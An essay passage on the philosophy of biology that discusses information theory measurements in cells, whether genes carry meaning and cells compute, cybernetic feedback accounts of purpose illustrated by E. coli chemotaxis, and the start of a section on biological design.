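Suppose a cell is equally likely to be in rich or poor water, and a molecule inside it has one shape that indicates rich water and another that indicates poor. In either kind of water, the molecule takes the correct shape 90 per cent of the time. Before anyone looks at the molecule, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards the odds are 90 to 10, and the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the molecule carries about 0.53 bits. The figure is this low because guessing at random would already be right half the time, and because nobody can tell which tenth of the readings are wrong.

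If the molecule worked backwards, taking the "rich" shape in poor water 90 per cent of the time, it would still carry 0.53 bits, because anyone who knew about the reversal could swap the readings. The formula doesn't distinguish a correct reading from an incorrect one, or food from poison. The measure is also symmetrical, so the molecule carries as much information about the water as the water does about the molecule. Meaning is not symmetrical, since the word "dog" is about dogs without dogs being about the word. Shannon wrote that the meaning of messages was irrelevant to the engineering problem.

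### Three measurements

To apply the formula to a cell, researchers need to know how much its response varies when the signal stays the same. In *Information Transduction Capacity of Noisy Biochemical Signaling Networks*, Cheong, Rhee and colleagues (2011) studied mouse connective-tissue cells and TNF, a protein that triggers inflammation. TNF makes another protein, NF-κB, move into the cell's nucleus, where it switches on genes. The team exposed cells to various doses of TNF, stained them after 30 minutes and measured the NF-κB in the nuclei of thousands of individual cells. The mutual information depends on how often each dose occurs, so they calculated the channel capacity, the highest value that any set of dose frequencies could give, and got 0.92 bits.

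Cheong and colleagues convert this to 2^0.92, or about 1.9, distinguishable doses, so a cell can tell whether TNF is present but can barely tell how much. The conversion is a rule of thumb. *Limits on information transduction through amplitude and frequency regulation* points out that one bit does not guarantee that a cell can tell two signals apart without error, and that the same bit may let it tell several apart less reliably.

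Measuring a second protein that TNF activates, ATF-2, added little information. ATF-2 carried 0.85 bits alone, and the two proteins carried 1.05 bits together, whereas independent noise in the two pathways would have given about 1.27. The team infers that much of the noise arises at the receptors, which both pathways share. Averaging over groups of 14 cells helped more, yielding up to 1.8 bits. A tissue can therefore adjust its response to the dose even if each cell does little more than detect whether TNF is present.

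It is less certain that a single cell has so little information. *Information processing in the NF-κB pathway* notes that differences between cells reduce the information available to an observer who does not know the state of each cell. When Cheong and colleagues followed individual cells over several hours, a fluorescent protein that marked NF-κB activity built up steadily in each one, but at different rates in different cells. An observer could mistake a cell that always responds strongly for one that has received a high dose. The rest of that cell's chemistry may be adjusted to its strong responses, so the cell may be able to use more information than the 0.92 bits an observer could infer from one snapshot.

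In a fly embryo, the signal carries information about position instead of dose. Early on, the nuclei along the embryo look alike, but four "gap genes" are active in broad, overlapping bands between head and tail. In *Positional information, in bits*, Dubuis, Tkačik and colleagues (2013) stained 24 embryos of nearly the same age to measure how well the levels of the four proteins indicate a nucleus's position in the middle 80 per cent of the embryo. Each gene alone carried between 1.75 and 2.26 bits. The four separate values add up to 7.8 bits, but the genes together carried 4.14 because their information overlaps. That is enough to locate a nucleus to within about 1 per cent of the embryo's length.

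The row has about 58 nuclei, so labelling each one uniquely would take log₂ 58, or about 5.9 bits. McGough, Casademunt and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the last bits of positional information*, report that correlations close this gap. Positional errors in nearby nuclei tend to be in the same direction, which makes the nuclei's relative positions more reliable than their absolute ones. Dubuis and colleagues also calculated how much information would remain if each gene were recorded only as on or off, as in the sea urchin model. The total fell to 2.92 bits, so a Boolean description of this embryo would lose more than a quarter of the information.

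An experimenter can see both the protein levels and the position of a nucleus, whereas the nucleus has only the levels. Dubuis and colleagues make this distinction themselves, and it leaves open whether the embryo uses the information at all. Petkova, Tkačik and colleagues (2019) tested this by calculating the best possible estimate of position from the four levels. The estimates correctly predicted later events in development in both normal and mutant embryos. The mutant results are more informative because abnormal gap gene levels can make the estimate of a nucleus's position wrong, and yet the later pattern followed the estimate. This is good evidence that the next steps in development depend on the levels in roughly the way the calculation does.

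A swimming bacterium presents a different difficulty, because its own movement changes the concentrations it meets. A cell swimming up a gradient meets rising concentrations, so its movements and surroundings are correlated even if it senses nothing. In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) therefore used a quantity called transfer entropy to count only the influence of concentration on the cell's behaviour. They tracked swimming cells to find out what changes in concentration a cell would meet. They then fixed other cells in place, changed the concentration around them by 10 per cent, and recorded the activity of the enzyme that attaches phosphate to CheY. They also recorded how much this activity fluctuated when the concentration was constant.

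In gradients that extend over millimetres to centimetres, a cell gets about 0.01 bits of information per second, or per run. Knowing whether the concentration is rising or falling would take a full bit. A guess based on 0.01 bits would be right about 56 per cent of the time.

The team also worked out how fast a cell could climb with so little information. If v is the drift speed up the gradient and v₀ the swimming speed, then

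v/v₀ ≤ F √(ln 2 · I / 12D),

where I is the information rate in bits per second, D measures how quickly random jostling turns the cell, and F is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how the cell runs and tumbles (0.53 for a typical cell). Because of the square root, a little information goes a long way. A hundredth of a bit per second allows a drift of about 6 per cent of the swimming speed. Real cells climbed at 66 per cent of the maximum for the information they had.

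Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, calculated how much information an ideal cell could get from the aspartate molecules that reach its surface. In shallow gradients, a real E. coli cell retains about a hundredth of that, mostly because of noise in its own chemistry. In a commentary, *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, Endres (2026) adds that in simulations the ideal cell drifts up the gradient only a few times faster than the real one, and that real cells may not need more information than they have. He also cautions that the work relies mainly on information theory and should be tested with detailed simulations of the biochemistry.

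Mattingly's 2021 experiments used methyl-aspartate instead of aspartate. *E. coli* responds to this close chemical relative but cannot feed on it, and the cells swam towards it anyway. A biologist might want to say that the cells were mistaken, but their mistake would not lower the number of bits, and making sense of it requires a different notion of information.

### Do genes carry meaning?

Semantic information is information that can be wrong. Most of the debate about it has concerned genes, which biologists often assume have it. *The Origin of Prebiotic Information System in the Peptide/RNA World* (Chatterjee and Yadav, 2019) describes genetic information as digital data plus meaning, and identifies the meaning with the translation of the data into a working protein. But a gene has many effects, and this account does not explain why only one of them counts as its meaning.

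In *The Concept of Information in Biology* (2000), the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith argued that natural selection plays the role in biology that design plays in engineering. A stretch of DNA carries information about an effect if selection favoured that DNA because of the effect. This allows for mistakes, because a gene selected for an effect can fail to produce it in a particular embryo. Maynard Smith also adopted Jacques Monod's point that genetic signals are arbitrary, in that the molecule that switches a gene on need not be chemically related to what the gene's product does. This is why a chemical that mimics lactose can trigger the lactose switch in *E. coli*. On Maynard Smith's account, the switch's response to the mimic counts as a mistake, because selection shaped the switch to respond to lactose. The bacteria that climbed towards methyl-aspartate made a mistake in the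 same sense.

He thought this account also distinguished genes from the environment. Nest temperature can determine a reptile embryo's sex, but selection did not shape the weather to have that effect.

The philosopher Paul Griffiths replied in 2001, in *Genetic Information: A Metaphor in Search of a Theory*, that neither notion of information singles out genes. In Shannon's sense, differences between animals carry information about their genes if the temperature is kept the same and the genes vary, and about the temperature if the genes are kept the same and the temperature varies. Whether a cause counts as the signal or as a background condition depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. Maynard Smith's notion excludes the weather, but selection has also shaped where a mother lays her eggs and what she puts in them, partly because of the effects on her young. If being selected for an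 effect is enough for meaning, those things have meaning too.

Maynard Smith can accept this reply and keep his account of meaning, but he would need other grounds for giving genes a special role. In *On the Theoretical Role of "Genetic Coding"*, also from 2000, Peter Godfrey-Smith looked for a narrower role that genes have and the environment doesn't. Cells build proteins by matching each group of three letters in RNA with one amino acid. Adapter molecules do the matching, and with different adapters the same RNA would give a different protein. The word "code" helps explain how a cell puts amino acids in order. A shopping list that includes cooking oil may lead to a kitchen fire without specifying one. Similarly, Godfrey-Smith holds that genes code for nothing beyond the chain of amino acids, because ordinary chemistry takes over once the cell has made it.

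Godfrey-Smith's restriction seems right for the word "code", and it keeps the one comparison between genes and language that molecular biologists have worked out in detail. It doesn't help with the bacterium, since neither aspartate nor CheY codes for anything in his sense. Maynard Smith's appeal to selection does help there, but it makes information depend on a cell's ancestry. If a cell came together by pure chance and matched *E. coli* molecule for molecule, it would swim up the same gradients, yet on his account nothing in it would be about food, because it would have no ancestors.

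### When does a physical process compute?

People who say that cells process information usually mean that cells do more than carry it. According to *Information processing in the NF-κB pathway*, processing converts incoming signals into one of a set of predefined responses. A cell that "decides" whether to kill itself combines many signals into a single yes or no. This requires discarding most of the incoming information, so the number of bits a network transmits is a poor measure of how much it computes. *Computation capacities of a broad class of signaling networks* (2019) proposed a separate measure of computation, which was higher than the usual capacity in two networks, including the one that regulates NF-κB.

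It is harder to say what makes any of this computing. A pocket calculator adds because some of its physical states correspond to numbers, and it moves from one state to the next as arithmetic requires. But such correspondences are easy to find. Suppose a rock warming in the sun passes through four states, a, b, c and d. If we label a and c "0" and b and d "1", the rock has run a program that outputs 0, 1, 0, 1. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a rigorous version of this argument in *Representation and Reality* in 1988. John Searle later argued similarly that so many molecules are moving in the wall behind him that some pattern among them must match the steps of a word processor. If they are right, cells compute only in the sense that everything does.

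David Chalmers answered in 1996 that the labels fit only what actually happened. A calculator would also have given the right answer to sums that nobody entered, whereas the rock's labels don't specify what it would have done on a cloudy day. This requirement rules out labels chosen after the fact, but it still counts many simple physical systems as computing. For example, a river that floods only when both of its tributaries are high reliably computes "and".

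Gualtiero Piccinini's *Physical Computation* (2015) sets a stricter test. A computing system must have the function of computing, and it must follow a rule that depends only on differences between its states, not on what those states are made of. The river fails because flooding is not its function. A stomach has a function, but it fails because digestion depends on the chemistry of food, and processing voltages instead would provide no nourishment. Addition meets the second condition because it can be done with beads on an abacus or currents in a chip.

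*E. coli* passes this test fairly well. Its swimming network compares concentrations over time, which helps the cell survive. Various attractants act through CheY, and the rings respond to CheY in the same way whichever attractant is responsible. Another protein that varied and stuck to the rings in the same way would work just as well. The network depends on particular chemistry only at its two ends, where it meets the attractant and the rings.

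### Cells as computers

In *Wetware: A Computer in Every Living Cell* (2009), the biologist Dennis Bray argues that the internal chemistry of a cell is a form of computation. Proteins change shape when other molecules bind to them, so they can work as switches, and networks of them can perform logical operations as electronic circuits do. In his view, this computation gives even a single cell an internal image of its surroundings and explains how it can respond to them flexibly without a nervous system.

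In *Bacteria as computers making computers*, Danchin (2008) takes the genetic program literally and treats the rest of the cell as the machine that reads it. He does so partly because viruses behave like stray pieces of program, which do nothing until they enter a cell that can run them. Computers do not build copies of themselves as bacteria do, so he argues that a bacterium's genes must provide a constructor and a copier, like those in von Neumann's self-reproducing machine. A dividing cell must copy the program almost exactly but need only reproduce the rest of itself approximately.

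The bacterium's response to aspartate supports Bray here more than Danchin, since the cell can respond without reading its DNA. Danchin says that computing would involve no intentions but otherwise declines to discuss what it is, so he does not answer Putnam's argument about the rock. He claims that cells create new information by manipulating coded strings, and compares this with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic can make statements about itself. This new information can't be Shannon information about the surroundings because, as Mattingly and colleagues note, the steps between a bacterium's receptors and its rings can only lose information about the signal. Copying errors and natural selection can produce genomes better suited to their surroundings, but much of that improvement is then due to selection.

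Other writers use "information processing" to replace the machine metaphor entirely. In *Rethinking cancer evolution*, Tez (2024) describes experiments in which researchers injected cancer cells into early mouse embryos and healthy animals grew, with descendants of the cancer cells in their normal tissues. He likens this to a car whose broken axle mends itself on reaching a smooth road, and concludes that a tumour is an information-processing system and not a machine. The experiments count against the idea that a cancer cell is irreparably broken. But a computer is both a machine and an information processor, so a tumour could be both too. Calling it an information processor also doesn't explain the recovery until somebody identifies which signals from the embryo cause it.

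### The brain

Brains are the hardest case, because if anything in biology represents the world, they do. When neuroscientists say that a neuron encodes something, they have usually found that its firing rate varies with a stimulus. In *Is Coding a Relevant Metaphor for the Brain?* (2019), Romain Brette objected that such a code may exist only for the experimenter. Suppose a neuron fires fastest for sounds from the left, but also fires faster for louder sounds. An experimenter who keeps the loudness constant can read the direction from the firing rate. The animal's brain can't rely on the loudness staying constant, and must work it out from neural activity alone.

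Brette adds that calling neural activity a message suggests a one-way chain from the world to a reader, whereas a brain is more like a loop. Neurons affect other neurons and muscles, the animal moves, and its movements change what reaches its senses. He thinks an animal has to learn about the world from the relations between its movements and its sensations. A list of correlations between neural activity and stimuli leaves those relations out.

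One can reply that a group of neurons that respond differently to direction and loudness could separate the two even if a single neuron cannot, just as four gap genes locate a nucleus better than one. Neuroscientists can also test whether neural activity affects an animal's behaviour or only correlates with the stimulus. In 1990, Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome trained monkeys to report which way a cloud of dots was moving. When they electrically stimulated neurons that respond to one direction of motion, the monkeys' reports shifted towards that direction. Brette could accept this result and still deny that the neurons encode direction, because activity can cause a report without representing anything. His argument would then depend on what representation requires, and neuroscientists cannot settle that by recording neurons alone.

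In *The Brain-Computer Metaphor Debate Is Useless* (2022), Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap argue that people who disagree about whether the brain is a computer are using different definitions. Outside computer science, a computer is a human-made device that processes inputs one step after another, which a brain plainly isn't. Within computer science, a computer is any physical machinery that could in principle compute every computable function, so a brain is literally a computer. They recommend that researchers state which definition they are using and move on.

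This is good advice, and it settles the dispute about the word. It doesn't answer Brette's argument about codes, because a brain could be able to compute any function even if a given neuron's firing rate didn't stand for direction. Their technical definition would also exclude the swimming network of *E. coli*, which makes one kind of comparison and cannot be given a new program. Bray's subtitle is accurate only in a weaker sense of "computer" that would include a pocket calculator.

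### If acting is turning inputs into outputs

One can describe what *E. coli* does with a rule that takes the recent history of the concentration and returns the chance of a tumble. Mattingly and colleagues did much the same when they derived their speed limit from a model that contains no particular molecules. If acting is only turning inputs into outputs by such a rule, then a simulated bacterium on a laptop acts as much as a real one, and so does a vending machine. Some people will welcome the conclusion that the simulation acts, since it is hard to see why only cells made of protein should be able to, but few would want to conclude that a vending machine does.

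The rule also leaves out what the swimming is for. The cells that swam towards methyl-aspartate followed the same kind of rule as cells swimming towards food, but methyl-aspartate did not feed them. This is a failure only if we add that the cell needs to eat. Maynard Smith can add this because he appeals to past selection, and Piccinini can because he explains functions partly by what they contribute to an organism's survival. In both cases the purpose comes from the organism or its history, not from the rule. A mutant whose rings responded the wrong way round would tumble more often whenever food increased, and so would swim away from it. Its enzymes could still carry as many bits about the gradient as any other cell's, and it would compute its rule just as reliably.

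## Control: feedback as an account of goals

A mutant *E. coli* that swims away from food follows its rule perfectly, so the idea of computing cannot explain why we think something has gone wrong with it. Control looks more promising, because a controller works towards a particular value and can miss it, as a thermostat does when the room stays too cold. In the 1940s a few scientists proposed that purposeful behaviour is self-correction of this kind, in both animals and machines. They became known as cyberneticists, after Norbert Wiener's 1948 book *Cybernetics*.

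### Purpose without foresight

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between how things are and how they are meant to be. He and Bigelow developed the idea into a general theory with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

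Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, defined behaviour as any change in a thing, relative to its surroundings, that an observer can detect from outside. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy for it, and passive otherwise, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, and random otherwise. A goal is a final condition in which the thing stands in some definite relation to another object or event. Purposeful behaviour may involve feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the behaviour along the way. Behaviour with feedback may be predictive. An amoeba just follows whatever attracts it, but a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is going to be. Hitting a moving target with a stone takes prediction of a higher order, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of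 both the target and the stone.

They meant negative feedback, in which a departure from some value causes a change that reduces the departure. They thought only some machines have a purpose in this sense. A clock serves its owner's purposes, but its hands do not move towards any final condition. A gun has no built-in target either, since a person can fire it at random. They called a torpedo that steers towards its target "intrinsically purposeful". Nicholson later used almost the same phrase to mean that a system's ends serve the system itself, which is not true of a torpedo.

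The feedback account appealed to scientists who distrusted purposes. According to Rosenblueth and colleagues, teleology (explanation by purposes) had fallen into disrepute mainly because people took a purpose to be a cause that comes after its effect. But a homing torpedo turns left because sound is already reaching it from the left, whether or not it later hits its target. An observer can also study its inputs and outputs without supposing that it wants anything. Mayr's genetic program, proposed eighteen years later, addressed the same puzzle and is compatible with feedback. The program explains why a warbler heads south, while feedback could explain how it holds its course in a crosswind.

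The theory also had a medical use. If a machine corrects its course too strongly, it overshoots, which produces a larger error in the opposite direction and makes it swing back even further. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The comparison with machines was a good heuristic here because it produced a hypothesis about an organ.

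Their definition of purpose is less consistent. They wrote that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", but they also described some purposeful behaviour as having no feedback. A snake striking at a frog, for example, moves too fast to correct its course by sight once the strike has begun. They might reply that the snake used signals from the frog to take aim, but aiming is not correcting an error. If the strike is still purposeful, then having a goal cannot consist in using feedback, which is only one way of reaching a goal.

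### A set point in a bacterium

*E. coli* has a feedback loop that biologists have measured in detail. Call *a* the activity of the receptors that bind aspartate, which sets how much CheY carries phosphate and so how often the cell tumbles. Aspartate lowers *a* almost at once, and the slower addition of methyl groups raises it again. If *m* is the level of methylation, a simple model is

d*m*/d*t* = *k*(*a*₀ − *a*),

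where *k* sets the speed and *a*₀ is the set point, the value to which the loop returns *a*. Methylation keeps changing as long as there is any gap between *a* and *a*₀, and stops only when the two are equal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* = *m* − *s*, where *s* is the effect of aspartate, and that *a*₀ is 0.5. In plain water *s* is 0 and both *m* and *a* are 0.5, so *m* stays constant. When aspartate arrives, *s* jumps to 0.4, activity drops to 0.1 and the cell tumbles less. The gap between *a* and *a*₀ is now 0.4. If *k* is 0.5 per minute and we update *m* once a minute, *m* rises by 0.2 in the first minute, which brings *a* up to 0.3. In the next minute *m* rises by 0.1 and *a* reaches 0.4, then 0.45 a minute later. Eventually *m* settles at 0.9 and *a* returns to 0.5, although the aspartate is still there. If the aspartate is then washed away, *a* jumps to 0.9, the cell tumbles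 more than usual, and *m* gradually falls again.

Engineers call this integral feedback, because *m* adds up (integrates) all the past gaps. This lets the loop hold its correction after the gap has closed. A correction that depended only on the present gap would never fully close it. If *m* were always 0.5 plus the gap, for example, *a* would settle at 0.3 after the aspartate arrived, because sustaining the correction of 0.2 would require a gap of 0.2.

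The return to *a*₀ matters because the rings that turn the flagella respond to CheY only within a narrow range, as *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* explains. A cell whose activity stayed low after its first exposure to aspartate would rarely tumble and could respond only slightly to a further rise in aspartate.

### From prediction to experiment

Biologists knew in the 1990s that *E. coli* returns to about the same rate of tumbling at very different concentrations of food. Earlier models reproduced this by assuming that the reaction rates in the cell matched one another very precisely. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed that the arrangement of the reactions could do the work instead. One enzyme, CheR, adds methyl groups. In the simplest version of their model it does so at a constant rate *V*ᴿ, because there are always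 more receptors waiting than it can handle. Another enzyme, CheB, removes methyl groups, but only from active receptors, so removal speeds up as activity rises. If *V*ᴮ is CheB's top speed and *K* is a constant for how readily it works, the two rates balance when

*V*ᴿ = *V*ᴮ*a*/(*K* + *a*), which gives *a*₀ = *KV*ᴿ/(*V*ᴮ − *V*ᴿ).

Aspartate does not appear in this formula. However much of it surrounds the cell, the rates balance at the same activity.

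Barkai and Leibler then tested a fuller computer model by altering its reaction rates and enzyme amounts at random. When they changed every quantity by a factor of two, more than 80 per cent of the altered models still returned to within 15 per cent of their original activity. But the time they took to return varied a lot, and in the formula the set point depends on the amounts of the enzymes. The prediction was therefore that changing the amount of CheR in real cells should alter the tumbling rate and the time to adapt, but not the accuracy of the return.

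Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) found this pattern. They engineered *E. coli* so that an added chemical controlled how much CheR the cells made, then filmed them before and after a large dose of attractant. Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, a chapter of an online course, reproduces measurements from cells with between 0.4 and 5.7 times the normal amount of CheR. As CheR increased over that range, the time to adapt fell from 22 minutes to 1, and the steady rate of tumbling rose from 0.19 to 0.65 per second. The precision of adaptation, where 1 means that tumbling returned exactly to its earlier rate, stayed between 0.82 and 1.16 with no clear trend. The course's text says CheR varied about a hundredfold, but its plotted measurements cover only about a fifteenfold range. That smaller range would still have upset a mechanism that relied on exact amounts.

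Yi, Huang and colleagues brought the word "control" into the explanation a year later. *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (2000) showed mathematically that Barkai and Leibler's model contains an integral loop. It also argued that any system that keeps adapting perfectly when its rates and amounts change must have some form of integral control. A system with finely matched rates and amounts could adapt perfectly without it, but only until one of them changed. If Yi and colleagues are right, Alon's measurements are evidence for an integral loop whatever the detailed chemistry is.

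Real cells only approximate this. Meir, Jakovljevic and colleagues (2010), in *Precision and Kinetics of Adaptation in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, measured a loss of precision at attractant concentrations as low as 10 micromolar. Still, "integral feedback" is one of the more successful engineering terms biologists apply to this bacterium, because it belongs to a mathematical theory whose other predictions about the cell matched experiments to a good approximation.

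### Is *a*₀ what the bacterium wants?

The bacterium's goal can't be *a*₀, the set point to which its feedback loop restores receptor activity. This is the obvious candidate if purposeful behaviour is behaviour under negative feedback, but in clean water with no food, the cell's receptor activity will be exactly at *a*₀ after a few minutes even though the cell is starving.

The cell makes progress towards food only while its activity is away from *a*₀. Swimming up a gradient lowers the activity, methylation gradually restores it, and the lag between them lengthens the cell's runs. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* that a navigating cell changes its own future inputs by moving, which can keep its sensors working away from their resting state. The integral loop keeps the sensor usable, much as a camera's automatic exposure keeps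 a picture from going white by adjusting it towards medium grey. It would be odd to call *a*₀ the cell's goal, just as it would be odd to say that the photographer's goal is medium grey.

Rosenblueth and colleagues would probably look for the goal in the wider loop that runs from the cell's movement through the water and back to its receptors, since they counted the amoeba's pursuit of a source as purposeful. But this loop has no set point. The cell has no target concentration of aspartate and no measure of how far it is from where aspartate is most concentrated. We say that it seeks food because we know where it tends to end up and what it eats, but the feedback equations would be the same if aspartate were useless to it.

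### A thermostat, a ball and a torpedo

A thermostat passes the feedback test. When the room falls below 20 degrees, the thermostat turns the heater on, and when the room warms up, it turns the heater off. The energy comes from the heater, so whether the behaviour is active depends on whether the heater counts as part of the system. If it does, Rosenblueth and colleagues have to call the whole system purposeful, and I see no reason they would object.

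A ball in a bowl is a harder case for the feedback account. If someone pushes it up the side, gravity drives it back towards the bottom, and the steeper the side, the stronger the push. The departure causes a change that reduces the departure, so the ball meets the definition of negative feedback. It also returns to the same place from any starting point. Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude it as passive, since whoever pushed it supplied the energy. This gives the right answer, but makes it depend heavily on where the energy comes from. A better distinction is that a weak signal in the thermostat controls a separate source of power, whereas nothing in the bowl acts as a signal. The ball also fails to correct for a lasting disturbance. In a steady wind it comes to rest off centre, while a bacterium in steady aspartate returns to its set point. But many simple thermostats would fail this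 test too.

The homing torpedo is the best case for the theory because it chases a moving ship and corrects its course along the way. But it also illustrates a problem that the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised in 1959. A cat may crouch beside an empty mouse hole. It is after a mouse, but there is no mouse to send it signals. Similarly, a torpedo chasing a decoy receives signals only from the decoy, so the decoy is its goal by the 1943 definition. To say that the torpedo has made a mistake, we have to refer to the purpose the navy intended for it.

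### Like behaviour, like purpose

Rosenblueth and Wiener returned to the subject in 1950 with a more general argument. If a mechanical dog behaves like a living one, they wrote, we must credit both with the same kind of purpose "if we wish to be consistent". Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Things that behave alike have the same kind of purpose.
2. Some machines behave like organisms.
3. So those machines have the same kind of purpose as organisms.

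Nicholson rejects the opening premise. In his view, behaviour is good evidence of purpose, but the purpose depends on the internal organisation that produces the behaviour, and very different organisations can produce the same behaviour. His example is a mechanical duck built in the eighteenth century by the French engineer Jacques de Vaucanson. It swallowed grain and later excreted, and it influenced debates about digestion among physiologists at the Académie des Sciences. After Vaucanson's death, someone examined the swallowing mechanism and found that the droppings did not come from the grain. Vaucanson had loaded the tail with fake excrement before each show, so the duck behaved like a living one without digesting anything.

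The cyberneticists have a good reply. The duck behaved like a duck only for a short time. Anyone who kept feeding it would have seen the droppings run out and the grain pile up, and dyed grain would have exposed the trick sooner. If "behaviour" covers everything a thing would do in any circumstances, then the trick does show up in the duck's behaviour, and perhaps every difference in organisation that matters would show up in behaviour too. Nicholson's own contrast between organisms and machines supports this. He points out that a torpedo that is switched off will still be there tomorrow, whereas an organism that stops working falls apart. An observer could discover this difference without opening either of them.

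But this reply makes the other premise much harder to defend. No torpedo behaves like a dog in all circumstances, since torpedoes don't eat, heal, sleep or lose interest. If "behave alike" means alike in every test, premise 1 becomes plausible, but premise 2 is false of every machine the cyberneticists could point to. If it means alike in the pursuit of a target, premise 2 is true, but Vaucanson's duck gives us reason to doubt premise 1. The argument needs a middle sense, in which a machine is like an organism in just those respects that bear on purpose, but the cyberneticists were still trying to work out which respects those are.

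Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote in 1943 that a study of internal structure "reveals deep differences" between organisms and machines, and that the ultimate model of a cat is another cat. They thought one could study purpose without examining internal structure.

### Guidance from outside

The biologist Daniel McShea instead looks for the organisation of goal-directed systems in something larger that they move within. In *Upper-directed systems* (2012), he starts from two features of such systems, which are that they return to their course after being knocked off it and that they can reach the same course from many starting points. He explains both by saying that the larger thing directs the system in a general way without determining exactly what it does. He has since described it as a field. For a torpedo, the field is the sound spreading from the ship, and for *E. coli* it is the gradient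 of aspartate.

McShea's account explains the bacterium better than the 1943 account does, because it puts the goal in the right place. The gradient leads to the richest water, and *a*₀ is only part of the mechanism the cell uses to follow it. The account also explains how the cell recovers from its many wrong turns. The gradient is larger than the cell, so it is still there wherever a tumble sends the cell. And because the gradient exists now, the account doesn't need a future state to cause the cell's present behaviour. Nicholson groups McShea with the cyberneticists because they all find the same sort of purposiveness in organisms and in machines with feedback. But his complaint that they ignore organisation doesn't quite fit McShea, who does appeal to organisation but finds the important part of it outside the organism.

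The ball in the bowl is a difficulty for McShea's account too. Gravity and the bowl are larger than the ball, and they direct it to the same place from anywhere on the side. McShea can say that they determine its path completely, while a gradient leaves a bacterium free to wander. But if someone shakes the bowl, the ball moves at random and drifts to the bottom only on average, rather like a bacterium drifting up a gradient. Either the shaken ball is slightly goal-directed, which McShea could accept, or goal-directedness requires a system to contribute something of its own besides random movement.

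We also can't tell from the field whether the destination benefits the cell. A gradient of methyl-aspartate, which the cell cannot eat, guides it just as well as a gradient of food. The aspartate also guides the mutant with the reversed response, leading it to the poorest water.

### Who fixes the set point?

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) note in *A Matter of Time* that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave stably. They argue that if we called something an agent whenever an observer could pick out a state it prefers, we could no longer tell standards that arise within a system from ones that a user imposes on it. So where a feedback loop's set point comes from may matter more than whether it has one.

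A thermostat gets its set point from whoever turns the dial, and a more sophisticated machine may also get its goal from a person. In the late 1940s the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a device of four linked electrical units. When its readings strayed outside a range Ashby had chosen, it switched among 390,625 possible combinations of internal connections until the readings settled. Nicholson quotes a critic, Cossa, who observed that an animal in difficulties tries one thing after another to survive, while the homeostat does so only "because that is what Ashby wanted of it".

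Barkai and Leibler write of the system comparing its activity with a reference value, *a*₀. This value is the activity at which the effects of CheR and CheB cancel out, and no part of the cell stores it as a number. In Alon's experiment, the experimenters changed the set point, raising the resting rate of tumbling by making the cells produce more CheR. No one sets it in a wild cell, where the amounts of the two enzymes depend on the cell's own protein production and partly on chance. A cell has so few copies of CheR that genetically identical cells end up with different set points. Selection has presumably kept the usual value in a useful range. *E. coli* cells respond best to a gradient when the ratio of CheR to CheB is close to normal, even though they adapt accurately at other ratios.

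Set points can also move. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early look back at cybernetics, credits the physiologist Walter Cannon with seeing that demands on the body may change the values it maintains. In a fever, for example, the body defends a higher temperature than usual, and the patient shivers at 38°C. Something must adjust the set point, and if that is another feedback loop, one can ask what adjusts that loop's set point. For a thermostat, the answer is soon a person outside the machine who changes the setting because they feel cold.

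In *Grounding cognition* (2021), William Bechtel and Leonardo Bich distinguish mechanisms that produce things, such as those that build proteins or move the cell, from control mechanisms, which measure conditions and adjust the production. An organism has many control mechanisms, with no single controller at the top. They influence one another, and the organism depends on them to keep itself alive. On this view, there is no final setting that determines all the others. The cell makes the enzymes that fix *a*₀, *a*₀ affects how well the cell finds food, and the food keeps the cell making enzymes.

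Selection fixed the bacterium's set point long before any cell now alive existed, just as a factory might seal a thermostat at 20 degrees. A sceptic can object that the goal is therefore not the bacterium's own, but a goal can belong to an organism that did not choose it. People inherit a normal temperature of about 37 degrees, and maintaining it serves them rather than anyone else. The sealed thermostat would last just as well at 10 degrees as at 20, and only the people in the room would notice the difference. But a bacterium whose *a*₀ drifted so far that it could no longer find food would eventually be unable to make CheR.

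## Design: organisms as engineered products

An engineer who finds a thermostat sealed at 20 degrees can probably work out why the manufacturer chose that temperature. Biologists reason about *E. coli* in much the same way. They ask what its methylation loop is for and say its flagella are well designed for swimming, although hardly any of them believe that somebody designed the bacterium.

"Design" can mean a maker's plan, which precedes the product and guides its construction. It can also mean the fit of a structure to a function. A flagellum's helical shape, for example, lets it push a cell through water by turning, which a straight rod spinning on its axis could not do. Finally, it can mean a research method in which one supposes that a part solves some problem, works out which problem, and tests the answer. A structure can fit a function without a plan, as when a fallen tree makes an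 excellent bridge, and a plan does not guarantee fit, since many carefully planned bridges have collapsed.

### Selection in the maker's place

In *Natural Theology* (1802), the clergyman William Paley argued that anyone who found a watch and saw how well its parts suited telling the time would conclude that it had a maker, and that the eye called for the same conclusion. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Richard Dawkins agreed that organisms are remarkably well suited to their lives, but attributed this to natural selection. Selection can produce an eye, which chance alone could not, because each small improvement persists and later ones build on it.

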